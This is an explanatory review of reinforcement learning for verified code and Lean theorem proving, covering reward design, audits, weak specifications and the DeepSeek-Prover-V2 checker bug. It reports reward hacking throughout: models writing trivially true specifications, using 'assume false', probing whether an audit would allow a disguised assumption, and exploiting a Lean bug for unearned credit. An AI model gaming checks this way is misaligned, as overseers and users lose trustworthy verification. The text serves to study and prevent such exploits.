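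Suppose a task has three postconditions and two safety obligations, and Dafny proves all of them except one postcondition. Then Ω = (1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.78. A program that doesn't compile gets 0. Because the system fixes the counts in advance, the model can't raise Ω by adding trivial invariants such as "true".

For annotation repair, the system adds *hidden probes*. It inserts the hints from a known proof into the model's program one at a time, and Dafny checks whether the model's own invariants are strong enough to prove each one. In the array search, "no x before position i" would be a probe, and a model that wrote only the invariant about the range of i would fail it.

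The system has to insert each probe as a separate claim, because Dafny assumes a loop's invariants while checking that each iteration preserves them. If the system inserted a probe as an invariant, Dafny would assume the probe while trying to prove it. Ma and colleagues tested both methods on programs with deliberately empty invariants. Most probes passed when inserted as invariants. When they were inserted as separate claims, only about a third as many passed.

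The probes play a limited role in the results. Code generation doesn't use them, since it assumes no known solution. Most repair tasks have none, because the system drops any hint that Dafny can prove without help.

In one repair episode, the model's four attempts scored 0.33, 0.67, 1 and 3. A pass-or-fail reward would have given the first three the same failing score.

### What each submission earns

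The obligation ratio is only one part of the score:

s = Ω − 1 (if the specification changed) − 3 (if the proof assumes something) + 2 (if the program honestly verifies)

An *audit* decides whether the penalties apply. It compares each clause of the specification with the original, ignoring layout and comments, and it searches for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. If the three postconditions are the only obligations that count in the array search, possible submissions would score as follows:

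| Submission | Ω | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program with a full proof | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Correct program, one postcondition unproved | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Third postcondition deleted, program returns a.Length | at most 1 | at most 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Program contains "assume false" | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| No submission | none | −1.5 |

An honest partial proof thus beats a full proof of a weaker specification, and assuming the conclusion is worse than submitting nothing.

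Ma and colleagues state that a program loses the bonus of 2 if its specification has changed, but the printed formula, taken literally, gives the bonus to any verified program that assumes nothing. Their logs match the stated rule. In one episode, the model submitted an essentially empty file, which Dafny accepted because there was nothing to prove. The file scored 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. With the bonus, it would have scored 1.4, more than any legitimate partial proof.

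In another logged episode, the task was impossible. A method had to return a whole number whose square lay strictly between x and y whenever y − x was greater than 2, but no such number exists for x = 4 and y = 8. The model worked this out and wrote "assume false", and Dafny reported success. The score was −3 because the submission had also dropped part of the specification. On its next turn, the model considered whether the audit would allow an "assume" without the word "false", but it ran out of space before submitting anything. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the audit is only as complete as its list of forbidden commands.

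At the start of training on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on the model. For the 35B model, the rate fell to nearly zero. On a second benchmark, SWE-Proof, it ended at 0.4% for code generation.

Some of the early failures were ordinary mistakes rather than cheating. In one repair task, the audit rejected a program because the model had rewritten a "for" loop as a "while" loop. All the comparison runs trained with the audit on, and even the pass-or-fail reward required a sound proof. The experiments therefore show that models stop breaking these rules when doing so lowers their reward, but not how much cheating they would have learned without the audit.

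### A false invariant can beat correct code

The partial credit can favour a wrong program. In code generation, the counts come only from the specification, so a false invariant in the model's program does not directly reduce the credit, but Dafny still relies on that invariant when it checks the postconditions.

If the loop in the array search declares both invariants but only increases i, without looking at any element, Dafny reports that an iteration doesn't preserve the second invariant. Dafny still assumes this invariant after the loop, so it proves all three postconditions. The program would score 1 even though it always returns the length of the array. The correct loop with no invariants would score at most 0.67, because Dafny can't prove the third postcondition without them.

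In one logged episode, for example, the model had to find two numbers with a given sum in an unsorted array. Its first program searched inwards from both ends, which only works on a sorted array, and it scored 1. Its last program correctly tried all pairs but lacked the invariants, and it scored 0.67 on its own.

The bonus of 2 limits the damage, since any honestly verified program scores higher than both. But if no attempt in a group verifies, training can favour the wrong program over the correct one. This is a translation error in the part of the reward meant to help in that case.

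In that episode, a second model added the invariants missing from the correct program, which raised the score from 0.67 to 3. Ma and colleagues first train this *proof specialist* on annotation repair and then freeze its weights. During code generation, it replaces the proof hints in each submission with its own, and the submission gets the higher of the scores before and after the replacement.

### How much the training helped

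For the 35B model, the shares of held-out DafnyBench tasks that passed both Dafny and the audit were:

| Training | Annotation repair | Code generation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| Imitating known proofs | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Partial credit, penalties and bonus | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On 124 held-out code generation tasks, the system trained with the detailed reward solved 116, and the one trained with the pass-or-fail reward solved 88. Without the proof specialist, the detailed-reward system still solved 110. These figures are probably all a little too high because each comes from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks, but this can hardly explain a gap of 28 tasks.

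Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, since a pass-or-fail reward provides no training signal there. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model was about equally successful at both kinds of task, yet in annotation repair the detailed reward led to only two more solved tasks out of 129.

Imitation training made the model worse. Ma and colleagues suggest that finished proofs show what a solution looks like, but not what to try when the current proof fails. Their reinforcement learning did improve the model's ability to recover from failed attempts. Among held-out episodes whose first submission failed, the share that still ended in success rose from 38% early in code-generation training to 54% later. Tan's model almost never recovered, but it had fewer attempts, no specialist and different tasks, so the reward may not be the main reason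 for the difference.

The choice of algorithm also mattered. Ma and colleagues first tried a method that trains a second network to predict the reward, but the training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that passed verification fell. The second network had learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to recognise, but its predictions barely reflected progress on the proof. They switched to GRPO, which needs no such network.

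Smaller models gained less. In code generation, the four models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters improved by 8 to 13 percentage points, and none solved more than 54% of the tasks. Some of the 35B model's skill carried over to Verus, a verifier for Rust that was not part of its training. The model's success rate on Verus programs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

### A perfect score on few tasks

SWE-Proof takes real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects. For each, the model has to write a small program that captures the required behaviour and prove it with Nagini, a verifier for Python. The 35B model's success rate in code generation rose from 56.3% to 100%.

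Ma and colleagues describe a held-out set of 109 tasks, but their perfect score probably comes from 32 tasks. The 56.3% they report doesn't fit 109 tasks, since solving 61 gives 56.0% and solving 62 gives 56.9%. It does fit 18 out of 32, and the 87.5% they report without the specialist fits 28 out of 32. A model with a true success rate of 91% would solve all 32 about one time in twenty.

The reported score of 95.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 matches 104 out of 109 tasks, but no whole number of tasks out of 32 gives that percentage. The trained model's apparent lead over it may therefore come from comparing scores on different sets of tasks.

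The proof covers only the Nagini program, which is separate from the project's code, so even a perfect score here wouldn't mean that the bugs are fixed. Ma and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the model also had to change the project itself. They graded the change with the project's own tests, which the model couldn't see. The share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and these percentages do correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 109.

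In the last evaluation, 95 of the 109 Nagini programs verified, but the model resolved only 79 of the issues. So in at least 16 cases, the model proved its small program correct but failed to fix the project. This resembles an environment-model error, because the verifier checks a model of the code instead of the code people will run.

The extra resolved issues aren't clear evidence that writing proofs helps fix bugs, because the training also rewarded the model directly for passing the project's tests. Without the proof specialist, the share of resolved issues rose from 62.4% to 68.8%, with no clear trend across evaluations. Each percentage has a standard error of about four points.

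### When the given specification is already weak

The audit checks whether the model changed the specification it received, but it can't determine whether that specification was any good. For the cowbell task, the program that returns 0 leaves the specification unchanged, contains no assumptions and meets the only postcondition, so it would score 3, the maximum, under Ma and colleagues' reward. The farm program that calls the helper would also score 3.

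Detecting a weak specification requires another source of information about the task, such as an English description, a set of tests or a program known to be correct. Tan's tasks came with English descriptions, but the reward didn't use them. In Ma and colleagues' code-generation tasks, the specification is the only full statement of what the program should do, though names and comments give hints. A model that exploits a weak postcondition in these tasks may be unable to tell what the postcondition's author wanted.

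Some of the DafnyBench specifications may well be weak. Tan's filter removed 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, though it removed some only because they were easy. Ma and colleagues excluded tasks that left nothing to write or already contained commands for skipping proofs, but they describe no check for weak postconditions. Their 93.5% may therefore include some programs that pass without doing anything useful, and nobody has measured how many.

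An easy precaution would be to try a few trivial programs on every specification before training, such as one that returns 0 or the length of the input, and to inspect each task where one of them passes. This would have caught the cowbell task and the array search without its third postcondition. It would miss a sorting task whose specification requires the output to be in order but not to contain the same numbers as the input, unless someone thought to try a program that returns an empty list. Running accepted programs on ordinary tests as well would catch more of these cases.

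Careful task selection can't solve the problem if the model also writes the specification. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model rewarded whenever Dafny accepted its specifications learned to write trivially true ones.

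## Models that write their own specifications

A model that writes its own specification can make it weak, whereas in Tan's cowbell task the specification was already weak when the model received it. Suppose the model gets finished code and has to add the preconditions, postconditions and loop invariants, which Dafny then checks against the code. The easiest postcondition to verify is `true`, because every program satisfies it. An audit that forbids changes to a given specification doesn't help here, because the model wasn't given one.

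Two research groups have therefore rewarded models for writing stronger specifications. One compared each specification with a reference, and the other checked whether it rejected wrong outputs. Both methods improved the results, but both measure how fully a specification describes the code, so if the code has a bug, a full description will include it.

### What makes a specification stronger

Specification A is at least as strong as specification B if two conditions hold:

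- A accepts every input that B accepts.
- For every input that B accepts, A allows only outputs that B also allows.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use the example of a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Its postcondition could be any of these:

| Postcondition | Outputs allowed for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | Outputs allowed for an empty array |
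|---|---|---|
| `true` | Any number | Any number |
| The result is at least every element | 5 or more | Any number |
| Also, if the array isn't empty, the result is one of its elements | 5 | Any number |
| Also, if the array is empty, the result is −1 | 5 | −1 |

Each postcondition is stronger than the one above it. The code satisfies all four, so Dafny can verify any of them with suitable loop invariants, and a reward for verification alone is the same for all four. Adding a precondition can also weaken a specification. If the last specification required a non-empty array, it would no longer cover the empty array, although the code handles that case.

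Sometimes neither of two specifications is stronger than the other. For the array in the table, "the result is one of the elements" allows 3 but not 100, while "the result is at least every element" allows 100 but not 3.

Weak specifications cause trouble in larger programs. When Dafny verifies code that calls a method, it uses only the method's specification, not its code. For example, if the specification of a method that finds an array's maximum doesn't guarantee that the returned value is in the array, Dafny can't verify a program that looks up that value's position.

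### Comparing with a reference

*Re:Form* trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Its dataset contains about 20,000 Dafny programs, most of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated from Python. Claude also wrote the reference specifications, and Dafny had to verify each one. The models first imitated 3,000 of these programs, then trained on another 4,500 with GRPO.

At first, the reward depended only on whether the annotated program compiled and whether Dafny verified it. The models learned to leave out clauses they couldn't prove and to add trivially true ones. One specification included the postconditions `500 <= 5000` and `"abc" == "abc"`.

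*Re:Form* then added a third reward, which a model earns if Dafny can prove two implications:

- Every input that meets the reference precondition also meets the model's precondition.
- For these inputs, every output that meets the model's postcondition also meets the reference postcondition.

Together, the two implications mean that the model's specification is at least as strong as the reference. The implications and ordinary verification each catch bad specifications that the other would accept. If the precondition is `false`, any program verifies because no input meets it, but the first implication fails. If the postcondition is `false`, the second implication holds, but no program that returns a result can satisfy the postcondition.

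The table shows results on 512 held-out programs. In each cell, the first figure is the share of specifications that Dafny verified, and the second is the share at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Imitation only | Rewards for compiling and verifying | With the third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 3B | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
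| 14B | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

When trained with only the first two rewards, the smallest model's output passed verification as often as the largest model's, but only about a fifth of its specifications were as strong as the reference. Adding the third reward lowered the verification rate at every model size and raised the share of strong specifications by 9 to 19 percentage points.

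For a harder test, *Re:Form* built programs that chain together several functions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. On 300 of these, the 14B model verified 14.0%, compared with 8.3% after imitation alone and 2.7% for Claude. The share with specifications at least as strong as the reference rose from 4.7% after imitation alone to 7.7%, a gain of only 9 programs. Because the baseline is imitation alone, this gain doesn't isolate the effect of the third reward.

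A specification's strength is hard to judge by eye, as one example shows. The code returns the position of a princess in a grid. With the first two rewards, the model's postcondition only limited the range of the coordinates. With the third, it specified that (−1, −1) means there is no princess, and that if neither coordinate is −1, the position contains one. *Re:Form* calls this postcondition strictly stronger than the reference. As printed, however, the postcondition places no restriction on a result such as (−1, 3), which the reference forbids.

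### Rejecting wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues measure a specification's strength without a reference. For each program, a language model proposes about five inputs, and running the program gives the correct outputs. The model then proposes wrong outputs for the same inputs, chosen to exploit likely gaps in a specification. Filtering leaves about 12 tests per program. A specification's *completeness* is the share of these wrong outputs that it rejects.

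For the array maximum, Huang and colleagues pair [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] with the wrong outputs 14, 100 and 3, and the empty array with the wrong output 99. Of the four postconditions in the table, `true` rejects none of these, the second rejects only the 3, the third rejects three of these, and the last rejects all four. But completeness measures strength only roughly. "If the array isn't empty, the result is one of its elements" would reject two of the wrong outputs, while "the result is at least every element" rejects one. Yet neither postcondition is stronger than the other.

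The reward has four stages, and each counts only if the previous one succeeded. The model gets 0.05 for producing a Dafny program, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 in proportion to completeness. The whole reward is zero if the model changes the code, uses an "assume" statement or writes a vacuous clause such as `ensures true`.

Without the rule against vacuous clauses, `ensures true` would earn 0.50, more than the 0.20 for an informative specification that compiles but doesn't verify. A less obvious vacuous clause, such as `500 <= 5000`, would still earn 0.50 if the rule failed to detect it.

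Huang and colleagues started from *Re:Form*'s imitation-trained models and tested the results on 232 of its chained programs. They also trained the same models with a reference comparison in place of the tests. The results for single attempts by the 1.5B model were:

| Training | Verified | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.7% | 17.8% |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 22.2% |
| No reward for tests | Below 4.4% | 19.1% |
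| No reward for verification | Below 1.7% | 29.4% |
| Reference comparison instead of tests | 3.1% | 19.5% |

Without the verification reward, the model had the highest completeness but passed verification less often than before reinforcement learning. A specification can easily reject wrong outputs if it doesn't also have to accept the right ones; the postcondition `false`, for example, rejects every output.

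The completeness figures apparently include specifications that failed verification. Dafny verified only 10.4% of the 7B model's single attempts, but the model's average completeness was 24.3%. Much of that score must therefore come from specifications that Dafny hadn't accepted.

With eight attempts per program, the 7B model verified 39 of the 232 programs, compared with 33 after training with the reference comparison and 26 after imitation alone. The abstract's 49.96% improvement is the relative gain from 26 to 39. Better specifications probably contributed to the gain, since they help Dafny verify the code that calls each method.

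The completeness measure favours the model trained on it, so the comparison with reference specifications is a fairer test. The test-trained 7B model also did better on this comparison, matching or exceeding the reference in 5.9% of single attempts, against 3.0% for the model trained on the comparison itself. One likely reason is that the reference reward is all or nothing, while the test reward rises with each additional wrong output that a specification rejects.

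Generating the tests for about 5,000 programs cost around $250 in language model fees. Training the four model sizes took about 3,160 GPU-hours, more than half of them for the 7B model. Scoring the attempts took 47.8% of each training step, but more of Dafny's work went to verification (53.5%) than to the tests (28.0%).

The tests run the specification as ordinary code, but some specifications can't be run that way. This excluded 17% of otherwise suitable training programs. Dafny could instead check each test by proof, but on ten sample programs this took eight times as long.

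### What each measure misses

A reference comparison can't reward improvements beyond the reference. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a method reports whether a list contains an item with a given name. The reference only requires that if the method reports a match, there is one, so a method that always reports "not found" would satisfy it. The model trained on references added that the method must report a match if the first item has the right name. The resulting specification is stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, but it doesn't require the method to report matches later in the list. It rejected 5 of 8 wrong outputs, while the reference rejected 2. The test-trained model required the method to report a match exactly when there is one, and its specification rejected all 8.

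The reference specification can also be less sensible than the model's. *Re:Form* examined 115 failures of its 3B model after training with the third reward, and classed 60 as weak, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. In its main example of a weak one, the code processes weather data. The reference precondition requires every reading, including humidity and pressure, to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius. The model's precondition requires humidity and pressure to be at least 0. This makes more physical sense, but it fails the comparison because it excludes inputs that the reference accepts, such as a humidity of −200.

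Tests have the opposite weakness, since they cover only the wrong outputs that somebody generated. Suppose the model writes the full postcondition for the array maximum but applies it only to arrays with fewer than six elements. This specification would reject all four wrong outputs in the example but allow any output for longer arrays. Hiding the tests from the model makes them harder to exploit, but the model could still learn that they tend to use short inputs.

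Another way to measure completeness is to alter the program instead of the output. MutDafny, a 2025 tool that Huang and colleagues cite, introduces faults into the code and checks whether verification then fails. If a method meant to return the maximum still verifies after it is changed to return the maximum plus one, its specification is too weak. A failed verification is harder to interpret, because the fault may have broken a loop invariant without violating the postcondition.

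*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests and reference comparisons to the same specifications. Five language models annotated Rust programs for 762 tasks, which gave 13,716 results. Of those that the Verus verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed input-output tests, a comparison with the reference and checks for vacuous conditions. The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Of those that passed the tests, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference.

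The other 36.8% aren't necessarily worse, because a failed proof may only mean that the solver stopped without an answer, and the reference may be at fault. For 84.1% of the accepted specifications that failed the comparison, Verus couldn't prove that the reference was at least as strong, so some of them may be better than the reference. *VerusEval* also reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. Repairing one of these references made 10 of the 11 specifications that had failed against it equivalent to it.

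Each measure can also be used to check the other. A reference that rejects only 2 of 8 wrong outputs, as in the search example, probably needs fixing before anyone trains a model on it.

### When the code is wrong

People often want verification because they don't know whether their code does what they asked for. Neither reward measures this directly, because the tests count whatever the code returns as correct, and Dafny had to verify each reference against the code.

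*Re:Form* tried its trained model on six small programs with hidden assumptions or bugs. For a faulty absolute-value method, the model wrote that the result must be at least 0, and Dafny rejected the code. The model exposed a faulty maximum method in the same way. But the methods were called "Abs" and "Max", which revealed their purpose. For a method that computes 100/x in whole numbers, the model required x to divide 100 exactly, although the code works for any x except 0.

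In a much larger study, *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming-contest problems. Of these programs, 903 gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each received both a program and its problem description, with no hint about whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for Frama-C, a verifier for C.

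If a program is wrong, a faithful specification must fail verification. But a specification can also fail because it is itself wrong or too hard to prove, so Wang and colleagues ran each program on up to 40 contest tests and checked whether its behaviour violated the specification. They counted a specification as faithful if it failed verification and accepted fewer than 60% of the runs with wrong answers. By this measure, each model wrote faithful specifications for only about a quarter of the wrong programs.

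That figure could be too high or too low. The 60% threshold is generous, and the definition doesn't require the specification to accept right answers. But people judged 41 of 150 sample specifications to be faithful, while the automatic method found only 29. For GPT-5.5, the method couldn't classify a third of all attempts. Some failures also had nothing to do with understanding the problem. More than 40% of the specifications from each of the other two models had invalid syntax or types. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the models' reasoning mode.

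Frama-C accepted a wrong program in 185 of the 2,709 attempts, or about 7%. Like a mathematical statement mistranslated into Lean, these specifications passed the formal check without expressing what somebody had asked for. Wang and colleagues classed 111 of them as misled by the faulty code and the other 74 as merely too weak. This split is less certain than the total, because once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its specification, running the program should violate the specification only on inputs outside the precondition. The runs therefore give little evidence of whether the postcondition describes the bug or is too weak to exclude it.

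The results on the 500 correct programs show why rewarding verification could make this problem worse. When the models saw only the code, their specifications verified in 22.7% of attempts, but this fell to 18.5% when they also saw the problem description. One problem asks for the number of cells in a diamond that grows in steps, and the code uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C proved it immediately. When it also saw the description, it defined the number of cells step by step, as the problem does, and Frama-C couldn't prove that the formula gives the same result. A verification reward would favour the copied formula, even though the step-by-step definition is a better check on the code.

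Giving models verifier feedback while they write specifications has a similar drawback. Wang and colleagues also had the models first work out the requirements from the description, then revise their specifications using Frama-C's results. A language model decided when to stop revising, because a faithful specification for a wrong program should never pass verification. Across the three models, this procedure raised the share of wrong programs with a faithful specification from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and got worse with more, possibly because it was adjusting its specifications to fit the faulty code.

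## Theorem provers trained on the Lean proof checker

For a theorem prover, the specification is the statement to prove. The checker is a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. Several groups have trained language models on verdicts from the proof assistant Lean, and some of these provers solve olympiad problems. Lean's logical core is small and many experts have inspected it, so it should be much harder to exploit than a traffic model or a set of tests. But in 2025 Lean users discovered that one prover had earned credit for proofs that were missing a step and had never reached the core.

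### Two layers

This Lean theorem states that n(n + 1) is always even (the symbol ∣ means "divides"):

```
theorem product_even (n : Nat) : 2 ∣ n * (n + 1) := by
  have h : (2 ∣ n) ∨ (2 ∣ n + 1) := by sorry
  cases h with
  | inl h1 => exact Dvd.dvd.mul_right h1 (n + 1)
  | inr h2 => exact Dvd.dvd.mul_left h2 n
```

The proof first claims that either n or n + 1 is even, and then handles the two cases separately.

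Lean's *front end* reads this text, runs the proof commands (called *tactics*), builds a fully explicit proof, and reports errors. The *kernel*, a much smaller program, then checks the explicit proof step by step. If the proof is valid, Lean adds the theorem to its *environment*, the store of definitions and theorems that later proofs can use.

People write `sorry` in place of a step they want to postpone while they work on the rest of a proof. Lean treats the missing step as an assumption, adds the theorem to the environment and prints a warning. Replacing `sorry` with `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic, would complete this proof.

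Besides checking that Lean reports no errors, a training system therefore has to confirm that the theorem is in the environment, that its statement is the intended one, and that its proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

### AlphaProof

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. To get enough training problems, they had a language model translate ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. According to DAIR.AI's summary, the model turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements and had a 60% success rate on a single attempt.

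AlphaProof follows the design of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned board games by playing them. At each point in a proof, Lean shows what remains to be proved. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how promising the position is, and a search explores the most promising sequences of tactics. AlphaProof can prove or disprove a statement, and it learns from either result once Lean has verified it.

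AlphaProof also keeps training after it receives one of the hardest problems. It generates millions of variants of the problem, learns from its attempts to solve them, and applies what it has learned to the original.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to four of six (Google DeepMind, 2024). This matched the score of a silver medallist, but the computation took days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

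A wrong translation often does little harm in training. Suppose the problem is to show that 1/n is positive for every positive whole number n. If the translator uses Lean's division for natural numbers, which rounds down, then 1/2 is 0 and the statement is false. AlphaProof can correctly disprove it with n = 2, and the reward reinforces the useful habit of trying small cases. Variants of a hard problem also don't have to match a question anyone asked to be useful for training.

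But the disproof does not answer the original problem. Anyone who wants that problem solved has to make sure it is translated correctly, and for the olympiad, people translated the problems by hand.

Training on some mistranslated theorems probably gives a prover worse habits. If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, anything follows from them, so the quickest proof derives the contradiction and ignores the conclusion. A prover trained on many such theorems learns to look for contradictions in the hypotheses.

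### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained two open models, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. The main reward was 1 if Lean verified the whole proof and 0 otherwise.

To get a training signal from hard theorems, they first broke the theorems into easier ones. DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, planned each proof in words and wrote a sketch like the one above, with a `sorry` after each intermediate claim. A smaller prover then tried to fill the gaps. If it filled all of them, the pieces formed a complete proof of a theorem it couldn't prove directly. This produced hundreds of worked examples for the large model to imitate. The intermediate claims also became training problems.

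Ren and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning with GRPO. In each round, the model made 32 attempts at each of 256 theorems, chosen to be hard but within its reach. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out intermediate claims from the plan. They trained the 7B model on the large model's output and then put it through the same reinforcement learning.

The 671B model's main results were:

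| Benchmark | Source of problems | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F-test | School competitions | 32 | 82.4% |
| miniF2F-test | School competitions | 8,192 | 88.9% |
| ProofNet-test | Undergraduate textbooks | 1,024 | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | Undergraduate competition | 1,024 | 49 of 658 |

On PutnamBench, the 7B model solved 23 problems when it wrote proofs directly, but only 11 when it reasoned in words first. It also beat the 671B model, which solved 16 when writing proofs directly. Both results are strange because on miniF2F and ProofNet, the 7B model did better with reasoning, and the larger model beat it.

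The 7B model solved 13 PutnamBench problems that the larger model hadn't, which brought the combined total to 62. Ren and colleagues noticed that the 7B model often used two library functions for the sizes of sets, neither of which appeared in the larger model's proofs. They presented this as a skill the smaller model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

### The unreported gap

The original report printed two of these proofs in an appendix. The day after the release, a reader pointed out a problem with them in *DeepSeek-Prover V2*, a thread that Jiang opened on the Lean community's forum in 2025. Both proofs relied on a tactic that searches Lean's library for a way to finish a step, and otherwise proved almost nothing. When the search fails, this tactic leaves a gap, as `sorry` does.

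Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, explained why nobody had seen a warning. To avoid repetition, Lean's front end hides follow-up messages about a gap it has already reported. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a failed search marked its gap as reported when it hadn't been. If the proof also contained a particular kind of second error, the front end hid that error too and stopped processing the theorem, without passing it to the kernel or adding it to the environment.

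Zhu reduced the problem to a few lines that seemed to prove a contradiction. No later proof could use the result, because Lean hadn't stored it. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, therefore called this a bad user-interface bug but not a *soundness* bug, in which the kernel itself accepts an invalid proof.

The distinction matters to mathematicians, but it didn't protect DeepSeek's training. Ren and colleagues had used the same testing setup as for their previous prover. Huajian Xin, who worked on both provers, explained that it relied on Lean's messages and counted a proof as correct if Lean reported no problem. This was a checker error, because the statements were sound but the proofs didn't prove them.

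The model could exploit the fault without understanding it, because any attempt that happened to contain both elements needed to trigger it earned the full reward. The second element came from the library functions whose use Ren and colleagues had singled out as a new skill. Zhu suggested that the model had instead learned "the skill to exploit a bug in the proving environment".

### How many proofs it affected

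Lean users identified three affected proofs, the two in the appendix and one among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. One of the appendix proofs didn't run as printed, apparently because of a formatting mistake. DeepSeek acknowledged in a July 2025 revision of its report that the 7B model had passed several PutnamBench problems this way, so the real number is higher.

| Result | Original | After checking | Reason for change |
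|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F-test, 671B model | 217 of 244 | 217 of 244 | None |
| miniF2F validation problems | 222 of 244 | 221 of 244 | Unreported gap |
| PutnamBench, 671B model | 49 of 658 | 47 of 657 | Two faulty statements |
| Extra PutnamBench problems, 7B model | 13 | Several invalid | Unreported gap |

The count fell from 49 to 47 because two of the statements were much easier than the original problems, not because of the gap. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, found this after running all 49 proofs through a stricter checker called SafeVerify, which they all passed. *Goedel-Prover-V2* uses the corrected figure of 47 as the previous record, which its own prover beat by solving 86 problems.

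It isn't clear which model wrote the faulty miniF2F proof. The original report attributes all but two of the validation solutions to the earlier training stage, in which a 7B prover filled the gaps in DeepSeek-V3's sketches. The two exceptions are in a different category of problems from the faulty proof, so the 7B prover may have written it, although one user took DeepSeek's revised table as evidence that the 671B model did. Because the earlier stage also produced training data, the faulty proof may have been among the examples that later models imitated.

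The gap in this proof hid a false claim, although the theorem itself is true. The theorem states that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. The natural approach uses the fact that the average of m non-negative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product, which is the product raised to the power 1/m. But as Zhu pointed out in a later thread, *A more robust RL pipeline?* (GasStationManager, 2025), the proof calculated 1/m with the division that rounds down. For m = 2 the exponent is then 0, and the intermediate claim becomes "the average of any two non-negative numbers is at least 1". This is false for two zeros, so no proof could have filled the gap.

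### Which checks would have caught it

The fault was present in Lean up to version 4.12.0. From 4.13.0 on, Lean reports the errors because its front end does its checks in a different order. DeepSeek's version was about ten months old, so upgrading would have prevented the problem. Zhu later found a related case that still produced no messages in newer versions, and Lean's developers fixed it for 4.20.0.

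Even in Lean 4.9.0, some routine checks would have exposed the faulty proofs. Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, goes through them:

| Check | Result on the faulty proofs |
|---|---|
| Build the file and look for errors | Missed, because the build succeeds |
| Run every stored theorem through the kernel again (lean4checker) | Missed, because Lean never stored the theorem |
| List the theorem's assumptions with `#print axioms` | Caught, because Lean reports that the theorem doesn't exist |
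| Compare the submission with a reference statement | Caught, because the theorem is missing from the submission |

Rute describes lean4checker as the gold standard in general, yet it would have missed these proofs on its own. It checks everything in the environment, but not whether the environment contains what it should.

The assumption check isn't reliable by itself either. Zhu found another fault, in Lean 4.19, where `#print axioms` could report that an unfinished proof assumed nothing. Building the file did produce an error in that case, so each check catches one fault and misses the other.

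### When the statement is wrong

A proof can pass all of these checks without solving the problem, because the formal statement may be wrong. This is a specification error, as in the Dafny tasks with weak postconditions.

In one CombiBench problem, for example, the hypotheses contradicted each other. DeepSeek's revised report describes how the model used the contradiction to prove the theorem. The kernel correctly accepted the proof because the theorem was vacuously true, but the proof does not solve the original combinatorics problem.

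Rute lists some common causes:

- Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0 in Lean, so 3 − 5 is 0.
- Lean gives division by zero a value, and the problem's author may not have allowed for this.
- The statement includes the case n = 0, which the original problem didn't intend.
- Ordinary language leaves a condition unstated. "Let x and y be two numbers" may assume that they are different.

Rute reports that some statements are false or vacuously true in both ProverBench, a set of 325 problems that DeepSeek released with its prover, and the version of miniF2F that DeepSeek used. In Rute's experience, every new benchmark has had such errors. Several versions of miniF2F now exist, with different corrections.

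In Tsoukalas's review, 2 of the 49 statements that the 671B model had proved were faulty, an error rate of about 4%. This rate leaves out any false statements, since those can't be proved. Joseph Myers, another participant in Jiang's thread, judged from experience that a 10% error rate would be pretty good for a benchmark, unless its authors had also formalised solutions to all the problems.

Such errors can raise or lower a prover's score. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's statements are faulty and a prover solves 80% of the sound ones. If the faulty statements are all false, the prover scores 72%. If they are all vacuous and easy to prove, it scores 82%. Rute suspects that correcting miniF2F, where false statements are probably more common than vacuous ones, would raise provers' scores. Myers notes that the errors matter most when provers already solve 80% or 90% of the problems.

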